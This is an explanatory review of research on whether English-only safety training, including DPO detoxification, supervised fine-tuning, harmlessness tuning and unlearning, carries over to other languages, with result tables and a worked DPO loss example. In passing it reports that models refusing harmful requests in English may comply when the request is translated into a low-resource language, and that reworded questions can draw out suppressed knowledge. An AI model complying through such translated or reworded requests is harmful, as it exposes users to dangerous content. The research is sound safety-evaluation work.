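# Does English-Only Safety Training Work in Other Languages? Detoxification, Harmlessness Tuning and Unlearning

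## What is English-only safety training, and what would it mean for it to work in other languages?

English-only safety training means making a language model less harmful using examples written only in English. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. The models behind today's chatbots read and write dozens of languages, so a developer who trains for safety only in English is counting on the training to also work for people who type in Hindi, Arabic or Swahili. Whether it does depends a good deal on which kind of safety the developer is training for.

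### Why the data is mostly English

Language models are trained in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a vast quantity of text, much of it from the web. It learns languages and facts at this stage, along with whatever abuse and dangerous information the text contained. Developers then train the model further on much smaller and more carefully chosen data, so that it answers questions, follows instructions and behaves acceptably. Most safety training happens in this second stage.

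English dominates the text that language models are trained on. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) reports that English accounts for about 40% of the documents in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, but about 90% of the pretraining text of Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta. Few developers publish such figures, so Takase and Honda had a range of downloadable models generate 100,000 passages each from an empty prompt and counted the languages in the output. For Llama 2, this method ranked languages in roughly the published order. The estimated English share was well above Common Crawl's, even for models designed to be multilingual.

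Safety data is also mostly in English. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models and found that 113 of them, or 78.5%, were only in English. Ten were only in Chinese, and there was one each in Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French. The count excludes companies' private data, and most of the 144 datasets are for testing rather than training, so it is only indirect evidence of what developers train on.

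The main reason for training only in English is the cost of producing examples in other languages. Fluent speakers have to write or judge them, which means spending working days on abuse and dangerous requests. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, describe recruiting native speakers for this work as slow and expensive. Using another language model instead often fails because it refuses to write or translate the harmful material. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, add that most standard methods rely on large annotated datasets, which do not exist for most of the world's languages.

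Researchers usually get safety data in other languages by translating it from English. Ermis, Pozzobon and colleagues did this in *From One to Many* (2024) when they extended work on toxic text to nine languages, because there was not enough annotated data. Good translation is not cheap. XSafety, a set of 2,800 test queries in each of ten languages, went through machine translation and then two rounds of professional proofreading, according to *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026). Translation can also lose meaning. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) warns that when a system translates a user's request into English before checking it, the harmful intent may change or disappear. When the translation is from English, Neuwinger and colleagues note, machine translation does not supply local context. For example, a slur that only one community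 uses has no English original to translate.

If English training carried over by itself, developers could skip most of this expense.

### Three different goals

Lemofouet and colleagues define a safe model broadly, as one that avoids harmful, illegal, toxic, dangerous or biased content and stays useful. Within this definition, researchers have pursued at least three goals that are easy to confuse.

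**Detoxification** makes a model less likely to produce toxic text, meaning insults, slurs, threats, sexually explicit or otherwise abusive language. Researchers usually score toxicity from 0 to 1 with an automatic classifier. A common test is to give the model the opening of a hostile passage and see how it continues. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) includes an example that opens with a speaker declaring that he hates gay people and is going to kill them. Before detoxification, a small multilingual model continued the Spanish version with further insults. After detoxification with English examples, the same model closed the quotation and continued in the style of a news report about the deaths of some young people. It did not object to the prompt or refuse to continue, but the new text contains no abuse, which is all that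 detoxification aims for.

**Harmlessness tuning** trains a model to decline harmful requests or answer them safely. Suppose a user politely asks how to forge a prescription for opioids. Neither the question nor a helpful answer need contain a rude word, so a toxicity classifier would have nothing to flag. The model has to recognize the purpose of the request and decline it. It also has to keep answering legitimate questions, such as a pharmacist asking how to spot a forgery, because a model that refused everything would be useless.

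**Unlearning** changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain material. A model with good harmlessness tuning may refuse to say which laboratory technique would make a virus spread more easily while still containing the answer, and a cleverly reworded question may then draw it out. Successful unlearning removes the answer. The model then does no better than guessing on an exam in hazardous biology, but about as well as before on ordinary biology.

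Detoxification and harmlessness tuning concern what a model does, while unlearning concerns what it knows. A habit learned from English examples might well appear only in English, but a fact that has really been removed should be gone in every language. If a model fails a biology exam in English after unlearning but passes the same exam in Swahili, the fact was either suppressed in English or stored more than once.

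Developers use both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference tuning for detoxification, and both for harmlessness, so if results for the two goals differ outside English, the choice of algorithm is unlikely to be the whole reason. SFT is further training on good examples only, such as harmful requests paired with suitable refusals. Preference tuning uses pairs of outputs, one marked better and one worse, and shifts the model towards the better one. Its most common form in the work on toxicity is direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns directly from the pairs, whereas older methods first train a separate "reward model" to score outputs. Unlearning methods typically disrupt the model's performance on a "forget set" of unwanted material and hold it steady on a "retain set" of material worth keeping.

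### What transfer would look like

Cross-lingual transfer is the effect that training in one language has on a model's behaviour in a language absent from that training. The model's pretraining data normally includes the second language, but its safety training data does not. Papers call this the "zero-shot" case.

Whether English-only safety training works in a second language depends a lot on how well the model already handles that language. Researchers call languages high-resource or low-resource according to how much text is available for training. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) divides them more finely, into six classes, using the number of Wikipedia pages as a measure of raw text and the number of catalogued datasets as a measure of labelled data.

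| Class | Data available | Example languages | Share of languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Virtually none | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 88.17% | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Some raw text, almost no labelled data | Bhojpuri, Fijian | 8.93% | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | A small set of labelled datasets | Zulu, Lao, Irish | 0.76% | 300 million |
| 3 | Much raw text, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Ukrainian | 1.13% | 1.1 billion |
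| 4 | Very much raw text, less labelled data than class 5 | Russian, Korean | 0.72% | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | Plenty of both | English, Spanish, Japanese | 0.28% | 2.5 billion |

The figures are from 2020 and measure how much data is available for a language, not how much any particular model was trained on. Russian is the second most common language in Common Crawl, yet the four models that Takase and Honda tested on school mathematics scored 9 to 16 points lower in Russian than in English.

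As a hypothetical example, suppose a model produces at least one toxic continuation for 50% of hostile prompts in both English and Indonesian, and English training lowers the English figure to 5%. If the Indonesian figure also drops to about 5%, the training has transferred fully. If it stays near 50%, the training hasn't transferred. If it drops to 20%, it has fallen 30 percentage points, compared with 45 in English, so two thirds of the effect has transferred.

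That calculation needs a "before" figure, which is often missing for refusal. If a chatbot complies with 2% of harmful requests in English and 15% in Bengali, its Bengali users are plainly worse protected. But if it complied with 80% in both languages before its English safety training, five sixths of the effect reached Bengali (a drop of 65 points, compared with 78 in English). A gap between languages therefore doesn't show that the training failed to transfer, and outsiders who test a finished commercial product can usually measure only the gap. *All Languages Matter* (2023), which tested four widely used models on XSafety, could suggest only as a possibility that ChatGPT's results were uneven because most of the work on its safety had been in English.

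Unlearning poses its own problem because a model may have had little to forget in some languages. On a test with four options per question, guessing gives 25%. If a model's score falls from 65% to 25% in English and from 35% to 30% in Swahili, the Swahili drop looks small, at 5 points against 40. But the model started only 10 points above chance in Swahili, so it lost half of what it knew. Averages over many languages can also mislead, since a good mean may hide a language in which the training did nothing. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about safety evaluation in general.

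A more serious problem is that a model can seem safe because it writes a language badly. If it switches from Korean to English, repeats one word or writes broken sentences, its toxicity score falls just as it would if it wrote civil Korean, because a classifier finds no insults in any of these. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) says that safety testing has this problem more widely, because free-form answers in languages a model handles badly are so unstable that evaluators often confuse safety with grammatical failure. Refusal scores are affected too. *The Language Barrier* (2024) reports that models follow instructions less well in low-resource languages and give less relevant answers. A rambling reply to a request for bomb-making instructions is harmless, but it isn't evidence that safety training worked. Likewise, a model that had lost its Swahili altogether would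 be reduced to guessing on the hazardous biology exam, and only a set of harmless questions in Swahili would show why.

Careful studies therefore measure how well a model writes in the prompt's language, as well as how harmful its outputs are. One measure is language consistency, the share of outputs written entirely in the language of the prompt. *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs* (2024) measured this before any English fine-tuning and kept only models that could write reasonably well in the target languages. Li and colleagues measured the fluency and variety of the text as well as its toxicity.

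The classifier can also cause problems. Li and colleagues used 17 languages because their toxicity classifier supported only those, and this kind of restriction tends to exclude the languages with the least data, where transfer is most in doubt. Classifiers can also make mistakes in the languages they do cover. Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen note in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* that classifiers trained in one language and applied to another may miss slang in low-resource languages and flag harmless dialect. Comparing a model with its own earlier version removes some of this error, since the classifier misses the same slang both times, but it would not help if training had replaced crude abuse with subtler abuse.

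### The puzzle of 2024

Around 2024, the evidence on English-only safety training seemed to conflict. The training looked weak for refusal. *All Languages Matter* had found some sign that English safety training generalises, but concluded that developers still needed to work directly in other languages. Several other groups reported that models that refused a harmful request in English might comply when it was translated, especially into a low-resource language. Then Li and colleagues found that preference tuning on English examples alone sharply reduced toxic continuations across 17 languages.

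They pointed out the conflict themselves, along with a similar one outside safety. Preference tuning on mostly English data had made models worse at answering questions in other languages, but tuning with an English reward model had improved summarization in other languages too. A year later, Yong and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 publications and still described detoxification as transferring to other languages and refusal training as not transferring.

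Some of the contrast may come from differences in measurement. Li and colleagues compared each model before and after training, while much of the refusal evidence came from finished chatbots, which don't allow that comparison. But measurement can hardly explain all of it, because *The Language Barrier* included its own training runs and found that training in low-resource languages, even on safety data translated into them, improved harmlessness little or not at all. English examples were apparently enough to make models less abusive in Arabic and Russian, but examples in low-resource languages did not seem to be enough to make models respond safely to dangerous requests in those languages.

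## How far does English preference tuning reduce toxic text in other languages?

English preference tuning can remove most of the toxic text that a model writes in other widely used languages, at least in fairly small models tested on continuing hostile passages. The main evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who trained six models on English examples alone and tested them in 17 languages. The share of prompts that drew at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 46% to 64% before training, depending on the model, to between 4% and 23% afterwards.

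### How DPO changes a model

The training method was DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). In an invented example of a training pair, the prompt is "The bridge opened in 1932 and", the preferred continuation is "carried trams until the 1950s", and the rejected continuation insults the people who built the bridge.

Training begins with two identical copies of the model. One, the reference model, stays frozen while the other changes. For each continuation, the method divides the changing copy's probability by the reference model's and takes the natural logarithm. A log-ratio of 0 means the probability has not changed. At +2, the model has become about 7.4 times as likely to write that continuation, and at −3, about a twentieth as likely.

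The loss is the number that training lowers. For one pair it is

loss = −ln σ(β × (log-ratio of preferred − log-ratio of rejected))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β (beta) is a constant that the developer chooses. Li and colleagues used 0.1 for their two smallest models.

At the start of training, both log-ratios are 0, so σ(0) = 0.5 and the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.693. Suppose training then moves the log-ratios to +2 for the preferred continuation and −3 for the rejected one. The gap is 5, and multiplying it by a beta of 0.1 gives 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is 0.622, the loss falls to 0.474.

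A smaller beta lets the model drift further from the reference model. With a beta of 0.5, the same log-ratios would bring the loss down to 0.079, and this pair would have little further influence on training. With a beta of 0.1, the gap between the log-ratios would have to reach 25 to bring the loss that low. Rafailov and colleagues also showed that each pair influences the model less as the model learns to tell its two continuations apart. In the example, the pair's weight drops from 0.5 to 0.38. A simpler version without this weighting could make the model's writing incoherent.

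The formula comes from the older approach with a separate reward model, in which developers train the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty, scaled by beta (β), for moving away from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues derived the ideal model under that rule. It multiplies each continuation's reference probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives β times the continuation's log-ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both continuations in a pair share a prompt, so that term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The difference is the expression inside the loss, so developers no longer need a separate reward model.

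The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected continuations. Log-ratios of +2 and −3 give a loss of 0.474, and so do −1 and −6, even though in the second case the model has become less likely to write either continuation. DPO can therefore make a model less abusive without making it more likely to write the preferred text.

The formula also contains nothing about other languages, so training on English pairs neither rewards civil Korean nor penalizes abusive Korean. Any change in the model's Korean is a side effect of changing weights that it uses for both languages. Li and colleagues trace this effect to neurons that promote toxic words in many languages at once.

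### The training pairs and the test prompts

The 24,576 English pairs came from *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024), and nobody wrote or ranked them by hand. The researchers had GPT-2, a small English model from 2019, continue sentences from Wikipedia in two ways. The preferred continuation was GPT-2's ordinary output. To produce the rejected one, they shifted GPT-2's internal activations during generation to raise a toxicity classifier's score. The two continuations therefore differ mainly in how abusive they are. When Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 itself on these pairs, its toxicity score on 1,199 especially provocative English prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

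The test prompts came from *RTP-LX* (de Wynter, Watts and colleagues, 2024), a collection in 28 languages. The collection began with 1,000 openings of English sentences from Reddit. About half were openly toxic, and the rest were milder but had led to something toxic. Professional translators adapted them to each language, replacing American references where local ones fitted better, so a Haitian version might mention Toussaint Louverture instead of George Washington. For each language other than English, the team also wrote or collected 50 to 100 prompts about locally sensitive matters. These had to be free of profanity, hard to translate into English, and likely to lead to something that would offend a native speaker.

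Li and colleagues used about 1,000 prompts per language. The 17 languages were English, Dutch, German, Swedish, French, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Czech, Polish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Indonesian. The test differed greatly from the training data in the kind of text as well as the language, because the models had trained on continuations of encyclopedia sentences and now had to continue abusive text.

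Each model wrote 25 continuations of every prompt, with some randomness so that they differed. Each continuation was 20 tokens long, roughly a sentence (a token is a word or part of a word). Each model produced about 425,000 continuations before training and as many again afterwards. Perspective API, a service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scored each one from 0 to 1 for toxicity.

### Three ways to add up the scores

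Suppose a model continues one hostile Polish prompt 25 times. Perspective gives 24 of the continuations a score of 0.05 and the last one 0.80. Li and colleagues report three measures, which treat this prompt differently:

- **Expected maximum toxicity** takes the worst score for each prompt, here 0.80, and averages these worst scores over all prompts.
- **Toxicity probability** is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that counts as toxic, with the cutoff at 0.5. This prompt is one of them.
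- **Average toxicity** is the mean of all the scores. For this prompt it is 0.08.

Now suppose training lowers the worst score to 0.45 and leaves the other 24 unchanged. The prompt no longer counts towards toxicity probability, but its maximum score has fallen by less than half and its average only from 0.08 to 0.066. Toxicity probability can therefore exaggerate an improvement when many scores lie just above the cutoff.

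A model can have a toxicity probability of 47% even if far less than half of what it writes is toxic. If every continuation had a 2.5% chance of being toxic, 25 attempts would produce at least one toxic continuation about 47% of the time.

### The results for six models

The table gives the averages over all 17 languages. "B" stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model.

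| Model | Parameters trained | Toxicity probability | Relative reduction in toxicity probability | Expected maximum toxicity | Average toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3B) | All | 46.8% → 3.9% | 92% | 0.502 → 0.157 | 0.121 → 0.028 |
| BLOOM (1.7B) | All | 45.6% → 6.3% | 86% | 0.493 → 0.185 | 0.122 → 0.033 |
| BLOOM (7.1B) | Under 2% | 49.2% → 14.5% | 71% | 0.517 → 0.269 | 0.139 → 0.054 |
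| Llama 2 (7B) | Under 2% | 55.5% → 21.4% | 61% | 0.557 → 0.314 | 0.142 → 0.061 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | Under 2% | 64.2% → 20.1% | 69% | 0.613 → 0.298 | 0.184 → 0.063 |
| Aya-23 (8B) | Under 2% | 56.8% → 23.2% | 59% | 0.559 → 0.303 | 0.150 → 0.062 |

Every model improved on every measure. The reductions are smaller on the measures without a cutoff, at 44% to 69% for expected maximum toxicity and 57% to 77% for average toxicity. These are still large effects, given that the training data contained no text in most of the languages tested.

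Including English among the 17 languages could inflate the averages only slightly. Even if mGPT had produced no toxic continuations in English after tuning, its toxicity probability in the other 16 languages would average only 4.1%.

A model did not need deliberately multilingual pretraining to benefit. Llama 2 and Llama 3 learned mostly from English text, but their toxicity probability still fell by 61% and 69%. Aya-23, built for 23 languages, had the smallest relative reduction of the six models. More multilingual models therefore don't always benefit more, but so few models, which differ in many other ways, are weak evidence of whether multilingual pretraining helps or hinders.

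### Why did the larger models improve less?

The four larger models improved less in relative terms and remained more toxic after training. The difference is less clear in percentage points. Llama 3 had the largest drop, 44.1 points compared with mGPT's 42.9, but it had started much higher. Starting higher is not unusual for a larger model. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) found that, within a model family, toxicity rises with size among base models, which have only been through pretraining.

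Li and colleagues suspect that the way they trained the larger models matters more than the models' size. They updated every parameter of mGPT and the smaller BLOOM. For the other four models they used QLoRA, a technique that saves memory by freezing a compressed copy of the model and training small added components called adapters. The adapters contain less than 2% of the parameters, so training has far fewer parameters to adjust.

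To test this, they trained BLOOM-1.7B with and without adapters, using the same settings and number of steps. The adapter version stayed more toxic. Both versions were the same size, so size can't explain the difference, and adapters do seem to weaken the effect.

It is unclear how much of the gap in the table the adapters explain. In the main experiment, training with adapters could continue for up to 20 passes through the data, but the BLOOM-1.7B comparison stopped at five. The adapters may have been at less of a disadvantage in the longer runs. More importantly, both small models had full training and all four large ones had adapters, so it is impossible to separate the effects of size and method in the main results. Full training of BLOOM-7.1B would have helped greatly to answer the question, but it would have needed far more computing power.

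### What the experiment isolates, and what it leaves out

The design's strength is its narrow training data, in which the paired continuations differ in little besides toxicity. As Li and colleagues note, *PolygloToxicityPrompts* had already found lower toxicity across languages in preference-tuned versions of Llama 2. But those models were trained on large, varied collections of preferences, so it was hard to know which part of the data had reduced toxicity.

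However, Li and colleagues did not train a model on English pairs that differ in some other respect, such as grammar or relevance. That comparison would show how much of the improvement comes from the contrast between toxic and civil text. The preferred continuations are ordinary text that follows sentences from Wikipedia, and a model that drifted towards an encyclopedic or journalistic style would also write fewer insults. The Spanish continuation that turned into a news report after training would fit either explanation.

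The result is also limited to 17 languages that Li and colleagues describe as high- or mid-resource, and among these mGPT improved least in Hindi, Korean and Czech. In a 2026 survey of the field, Dan and colleagues conclude that safety methods that work in English routinely do worse in low-resource languages and in those with complex word forms. Li and colleagues' result doesn't contradict this, because it includes no low-resource languages.

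The experiment also doesn't show what happens to abuse that is specific to one culture. The locally written prompts make up less than a tenth of RTP-LX, so they could have little effect on the averages, and Li and colleagues did not analyse them separately. English training might reduce this kind of abuse less, because the rejected continuations contain only what GPT-2 could write and an English classifier could recognize. De Wynter and colleagues give the example of Thailand, where even "What is the role of a monarch in a country?" could lead to an answer that offends some readers. The English pairs may contain nothing similar to that question or answer.

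Finally, a model continuing a text fragment for 20 tokens is quite different from a chat assistant, which answers at length, follows instructions and has usually had some safety training already.

### How much do the toxicity scores mean?

All the figures in the table depend on Perspective API, which is a weaker measure than its popularity suggests. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied it. The cutoff for "toxic" is a convention, since a score of 0.5, as they point out, doesn't correspond to any particular severity of abuse or level of agreement among readers.

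Perspective's scores also differ between languages for reasons unrelated to the text. Hartmann and colleagues cite one study in which Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97, and another in which it rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. *Aya Model* (2024) also reports that Perspective consistently rated some languages as more toxic when the model's developers translated one set of English prompts into many languages. mGPT's final 3.9% is therefore the share of prompts that produced text Perspective recognizes as toxic. Native speakers might well find a higher share in Hindi and a lower one in German.

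The training and the test may also miss the same kinds of abuse. The classifier that steered GPT-2 towards abuse was trained on comments published by Jigsaw, which also built Perspective. If both miss a kind of abuse, such as insults that rely on background knowledge, the pairs won't teach a model to avoid it and the scores won't reflect that it remains. This doesn't explain the drop in crude abuse, which such classifiers detect best.

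Nobody will be able to repeat the measurement exactly after December 31, 2026, when Perspective will shut down, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw has also retrained the underlying model without announcing every change. Hartmann and colleagues describe a case in which rescoring a well-known set of English prompts with a later version roughly halved the number that counted as toxic. Before-and-after scores from the same study are therefore much safer to compare than scores from different years. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million existing texts, but this archive can't be used to score what a new model writes.

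### Do newer models show the same effect?

Later experiments fill some of these gaps, but their models still date from 2024 or earlier and have at most 9 billion parameters. These models are far less capable than the assistants people use at the end of 2026.

The closest thing to a replication is *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*. It used the same English pairs, test prompts, languages and scorer, but started with models that developers had already trained to follow instructions, including Llama 3.1 Instruct. Despite that training, the seven candidate models had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.40 to 0.54 outside English before detoxification, not far below the 0.49 to 0.61 that Li and colleagues measured. Aya-23 appears in both studies, with similar starting scores of 0.541 and 0.559.

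DPO on the English pairs again reduced toxicity in other languages, so the effect is not limited to models that have only been pretrained. The study counted only continuations in the language of the prompt, so a model could not improve its score by switching to English. However, detoxification often made the models worse at writing other languages.

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, offer a less direct check. They also used DPO in English, with 2,889 pairs, but their prompts were harmful requests, with a refusal as the preferred response and a harmful answer as the rejected one. They started from a version of Llama 3.1 8B that someone else had altered to rarely refuse. They then tested the tuned model on RTP-LX prompts in 12 European languages, using classifiers that label responses as harmful or not instead of Perspective.

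The share of harmful responses fell from 8.0% to 0.5% in English and from an average of 19.0% to 1.0% in the other 11 languages, relative reductions of 94% and 95%. Four of those languages (Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian) were not among the 17 that Li and colleagues could test. In Latvian, the share fell from 10.2% to 0.2%. Training on all 12 languages, with twelve times as many pairs, did no better than training on English alone. An average of 2.2% of responses across the 12 languages were still harmful, compared with 1.0% after English-only training.

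The results were a little less even across languages on prompts from *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, which cover eight of the languages. The share of harmful responses fell from 20.4% to 0.7% in English and from 19.2% to 3.4% on average in the other seven. In percentage points, the average drop in those seven was about four fifths of the drop in English.

Llama 3.1 had received safety training before it was altered, so the English pairs may partly have revived old behaviour. But they must have done more than that, because the unaltered model gave harmful responses to 5.8% of the RTP-LX prompts, compared with 1.0% for the retrained model. Language switching is a bigger reason to treat these figures with caution. On a separate set of harmful requests, Krasnodębska and colleagues found that English-only training cut the share of answers in the user's language from 88% to 45% for German and from 74%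 to 23% for Slovak. If the model behaved similarly on RTP-LX, many of its harmless responses to Slovak prompts were not in Slovak.

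## Does the result hold for other training methods, and what does it cost?

English DPO makes models less toxic in other languages, but supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on civil English text has usually left models about as toxic as before, or more so. After DPO, some models write less fluently in other languages, and at least one switches to English more often.

### DPO and SFT on the same models

The most direct comparison is *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, by Vera Neplenbroek, Arianna Bisazza and Raquel Fernández. They started with seven models already trained to follow instructions. To test whether each model could keep to the language of its prompt, they had it continue up to 1,000 harmless sentences, such as "The door was already open", in each of 20 languages. When the prompt wasn't in English, Llama 3 Instruct stayed in the right language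 only 15.1% of the time, Mistral 7B Instruct 30.5% and the smaller Gemma 2 model 54.4%.

The researchers dropped these three models and kept Aya 23, Aya Expanse, Llama 3.1 Instruct and Gemma 2 9B, which scored between 72.3% and 82.7%. Their results therefore cover models that were already fairly good at other languages.

They then tried three kinds of English training. For DPO, they used the same English pairs as Li and colleagues. For one version of SFT, they used about 95,000 comments from news websites, chosen because fewer than 10% of annotators had marked them as toxic. For the other, they used only the preferred halves of the DPO pairs, so the models were trained on the same civil text as in DPO but not on the toxic text.

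The table gives expected maximum toxicity, averaged over the 16 non-English languages tested. It counts only continuations in the language of the prompt.

| Model | Before | After DPO | After SFT on civil comments | After SFT on preferred halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 | 0.541 | 0.318 | 0.570 | 0.576 |
| Aya Expanse | 0.472 | 0.284 | 0.535 | 0.534 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 0.539 | 0.341 | 0.571 | 0.566 |
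| Gemma 2 9B | 0.481 | 0.442 | 0.559 | 0.571 |

DPO lowered toxicity in all four models, by 37% to 41% in three of them but only 8% in Gemma. (Elsewhere, Neplenbroek and colleagues give Gemma's starting score as 0.495, which would make the drop 11%.) The result for Aya 23 is close to the 46% drop that Li and colleagues measured, even though Li's team trained for up to 20 passes through the data and Neplenbroek's for only one.

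Both forms of SFT made every model more toxic. This happened even in English, the training language, so poor transfer to other languages doesn't explain the failure.

One of the researchers and an outside annotator also read the 100 most toxic and 100 least toxic continuations from each original model, in English and two other languages. They compared these with what the trained models wrote for the same prompts. Models trained on the preferred halves produced the most explicit slurs. Models trained on civil comments often repeated the hostile part of the prompt or continued in a hostile tone without slurs. After DPO, the models tended to treat the hostile prompt as a quotation in a news story. Aya Expanse, for example, finished a string of insults and then attributed it to a Canadian family. The original models had already done this in their least toxic continuations, so DPO seems to have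 made an existing pattern more common.

### Why might the rejected examples matter?

SFT makes a model more likely to write the texts it trains on. That added probability comes from other continuations, and very little of it comes from abuse if abuse was already unlikely. For example, an insult might have had one chance in 100,000 of following "The bridge opened in 1932 and". Training on "carried trams until the 1950s" mostly takes probability from other civil endings, such as "closed in 1970". DPO trains the model to favor the civil ending over the insult, so it changes whatever in the model makes insults more or less likely. This could matter later, when the model is given a hostile prompt and an insult is no longer a remote possibility.

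This would explain why SFT did not help, but not why it did harm. Training on plain text may have undone some of the models' earlier safety training. Gemma's results fit this explanation, because its base version scored 0.597 and SFT moved the instruction-tuned version towards that score. Llama 3.1's results do not fit, because SFT raised the instruction-tuned version's score even though the base version scored slightly lower, at 0.517.

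The comparison is also not entirely fair. Neplenbroek and colleagues used a learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, 30 times higher for SFT than for DPO. SFT also lacks DPO's restraint on how far the model can drift from its original state. Gentler SFT might have done less damage, but that alone would not make it reduce toxicity.

SFT can work when the training text itself counters the unwanted behaviour. The same study also applied SFT to English sentences in which annotators had changed demographic details, for example turning "women like shopping" into "men like shopping". This reduced stereotyping in other languages in nearly all cases. The edited example contradicts a particular stereotype, whereas a polite comment about house prices does not counter an insult. Rejected examples may therefore be one of several ways to show a model what to avoid.

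### Does it help to train in a language other than English?

Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking mBad!*, tested SFT with much less data and with different training languages. They used a collection of toxic sentences that people had rewritten to be civil while keeping the meaning. For each run, they trained a model on 300 of the civil versions in a single language: Arabic, Chinese, English, German, Hindi, Russian or Spanish. They then asked the model to complete toxic sentences in seven languages and averaged the Perspective scores, expressed here out of 100. (Their tables list Amharic among the test languages where their text names Chinese.)

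The table shows how average toxicity changed with four of the training languages. A minus sign means that the model became less toxic.

| Model | Before | English training | Spanish training | German training | Hindi training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse (8B) | 23.05 | +1.97 | −10.41 | −9.31 | +9.57 |
| Aya 23 (8B) | 22.96 | +0.80 | −11.11 | −6.41 | +3.63 |
| BLOOM (7.1B) | 19.90 | −0.09 | −8.38 | −7.05 | +3.55 |
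| mT5-large | 24.51 | −14.70 | −14.72 | −14.59 | −14.88 |

English training raised Aya Expanse's average toxicity by 1.97 points, while Spanish training lowered it by 10.41. Beniwal and colleagues write that English training reduced toxicity by 2.34 points, but in their table that figure is for Arabic. These results are for toxic sentences whose civil versions were in the training data. Results were similar on a separate set of 100 sentences, with a rise of 2.89 points for English and a fall of 10.60 for Spanish.

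As in the larger study, English SFT often failed in English itself. Aya Expanse became 1.41 points more toxic on English sentences, and BLOOM became 12.43 points more toxic. English training also doubled Aya Expanse's average toxicity after civil sentences, from 10.5 to 21.0. The training data may be part of the reason. A civil rewrite of an insult can still be hostile, as when "he's an idiot" becomes "he isn't very bright", so the models may have been learning to write like people in an online argument.

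Spanish training reduced toxicity, but it also raised Aya Expanse's average perplexity on civil sentences from 35 to 123. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so some of the drop in toxicity may reflect damage to the model. Damage is unlikely to explain every reduction, because German training lowered both toxicity and average perplexity, although it raised perplexity on German text.

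The results for mT5-large, an older and smaller model, look suspicious for another reason. Its toxicity fell by 14 to 15 points regardless of the training language. The training language would probably make some difference if detoxification were transferring between languages, so such even results suggest that fine-tuning of any kind changed how the model completed sentences.

Knowledge editing, which makes targeted changes to a model's weights to alter particular responses instead of training on a large dataset, has also transferred poorly. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) reports that edits made with English data protected most models much less well when attacks were translated into other languages. The main exception was Qwen2-7B with one of the editing methods. The attacks were intended to draw out unsafe answers, so the test is as relevant to harmlessness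 as to toxic text.

### How much worse do the models write?

Researchers usually measure fluency by perplexity. A separate model reads the text and gives a probability for each token, based on what came before:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability of each token. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Lower values mean more predictable text, which usually reads more smoothly. Li and colleagues used a multilingual model called mT5-XL as the reader. They took the median for each language because a few garbled continuations had enormous scores.

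They also measured diversity as the shares of distinct words, two-word sequences and three-word sequences in each prompt's continuations. The table gives averages over their 17 languages before and after English DPO.

| Model | Perplexity | Distinct words | Distinct two-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3B) | 18.74 → 23.68 | 0.520 → 0.487 | 0.825 → 0.807 |
| BLOOM (1.7B) | 18.56 → 25.38 | 0.518 → 0.522 | 0.816 → 0.819 |
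| BLOOM (7.1B) | 19.07 → 21.59 | 0.513 → 0.520 | 0.810 → 0.812 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 14.31 → 17.01 | 0.569 → 0.530 | 0.801 → 0.756 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 16.27 → 19.93 | 0.527 → 0.475 | 0.803 → 0.743 |
| Aya-23 (8B) | 15.84 → 18.32 | 0.509 → 0.428 | 0.781 → 0.660 |

Perplexity rose in every model, by 26% and 37% in the two small models and by 13% to 22% in the others. The two small models had full training and the largest reductions in toxicity. When Li and colleagues trained mGPT at five different learning rates, higher rates gave less toxicity but higher perplexity, so developers can trade one against the other to some extent.

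Perplexity can rise here even when the writing is no worse. About 40% of the test prompts contain toxic words, and the most predictable continuation of an insult is another insult. The reader model therefore assigns higher perplexity to a continuation that changes the subject, even if its grammar is perfect. Li and colleagues attribute the trade-off to this.

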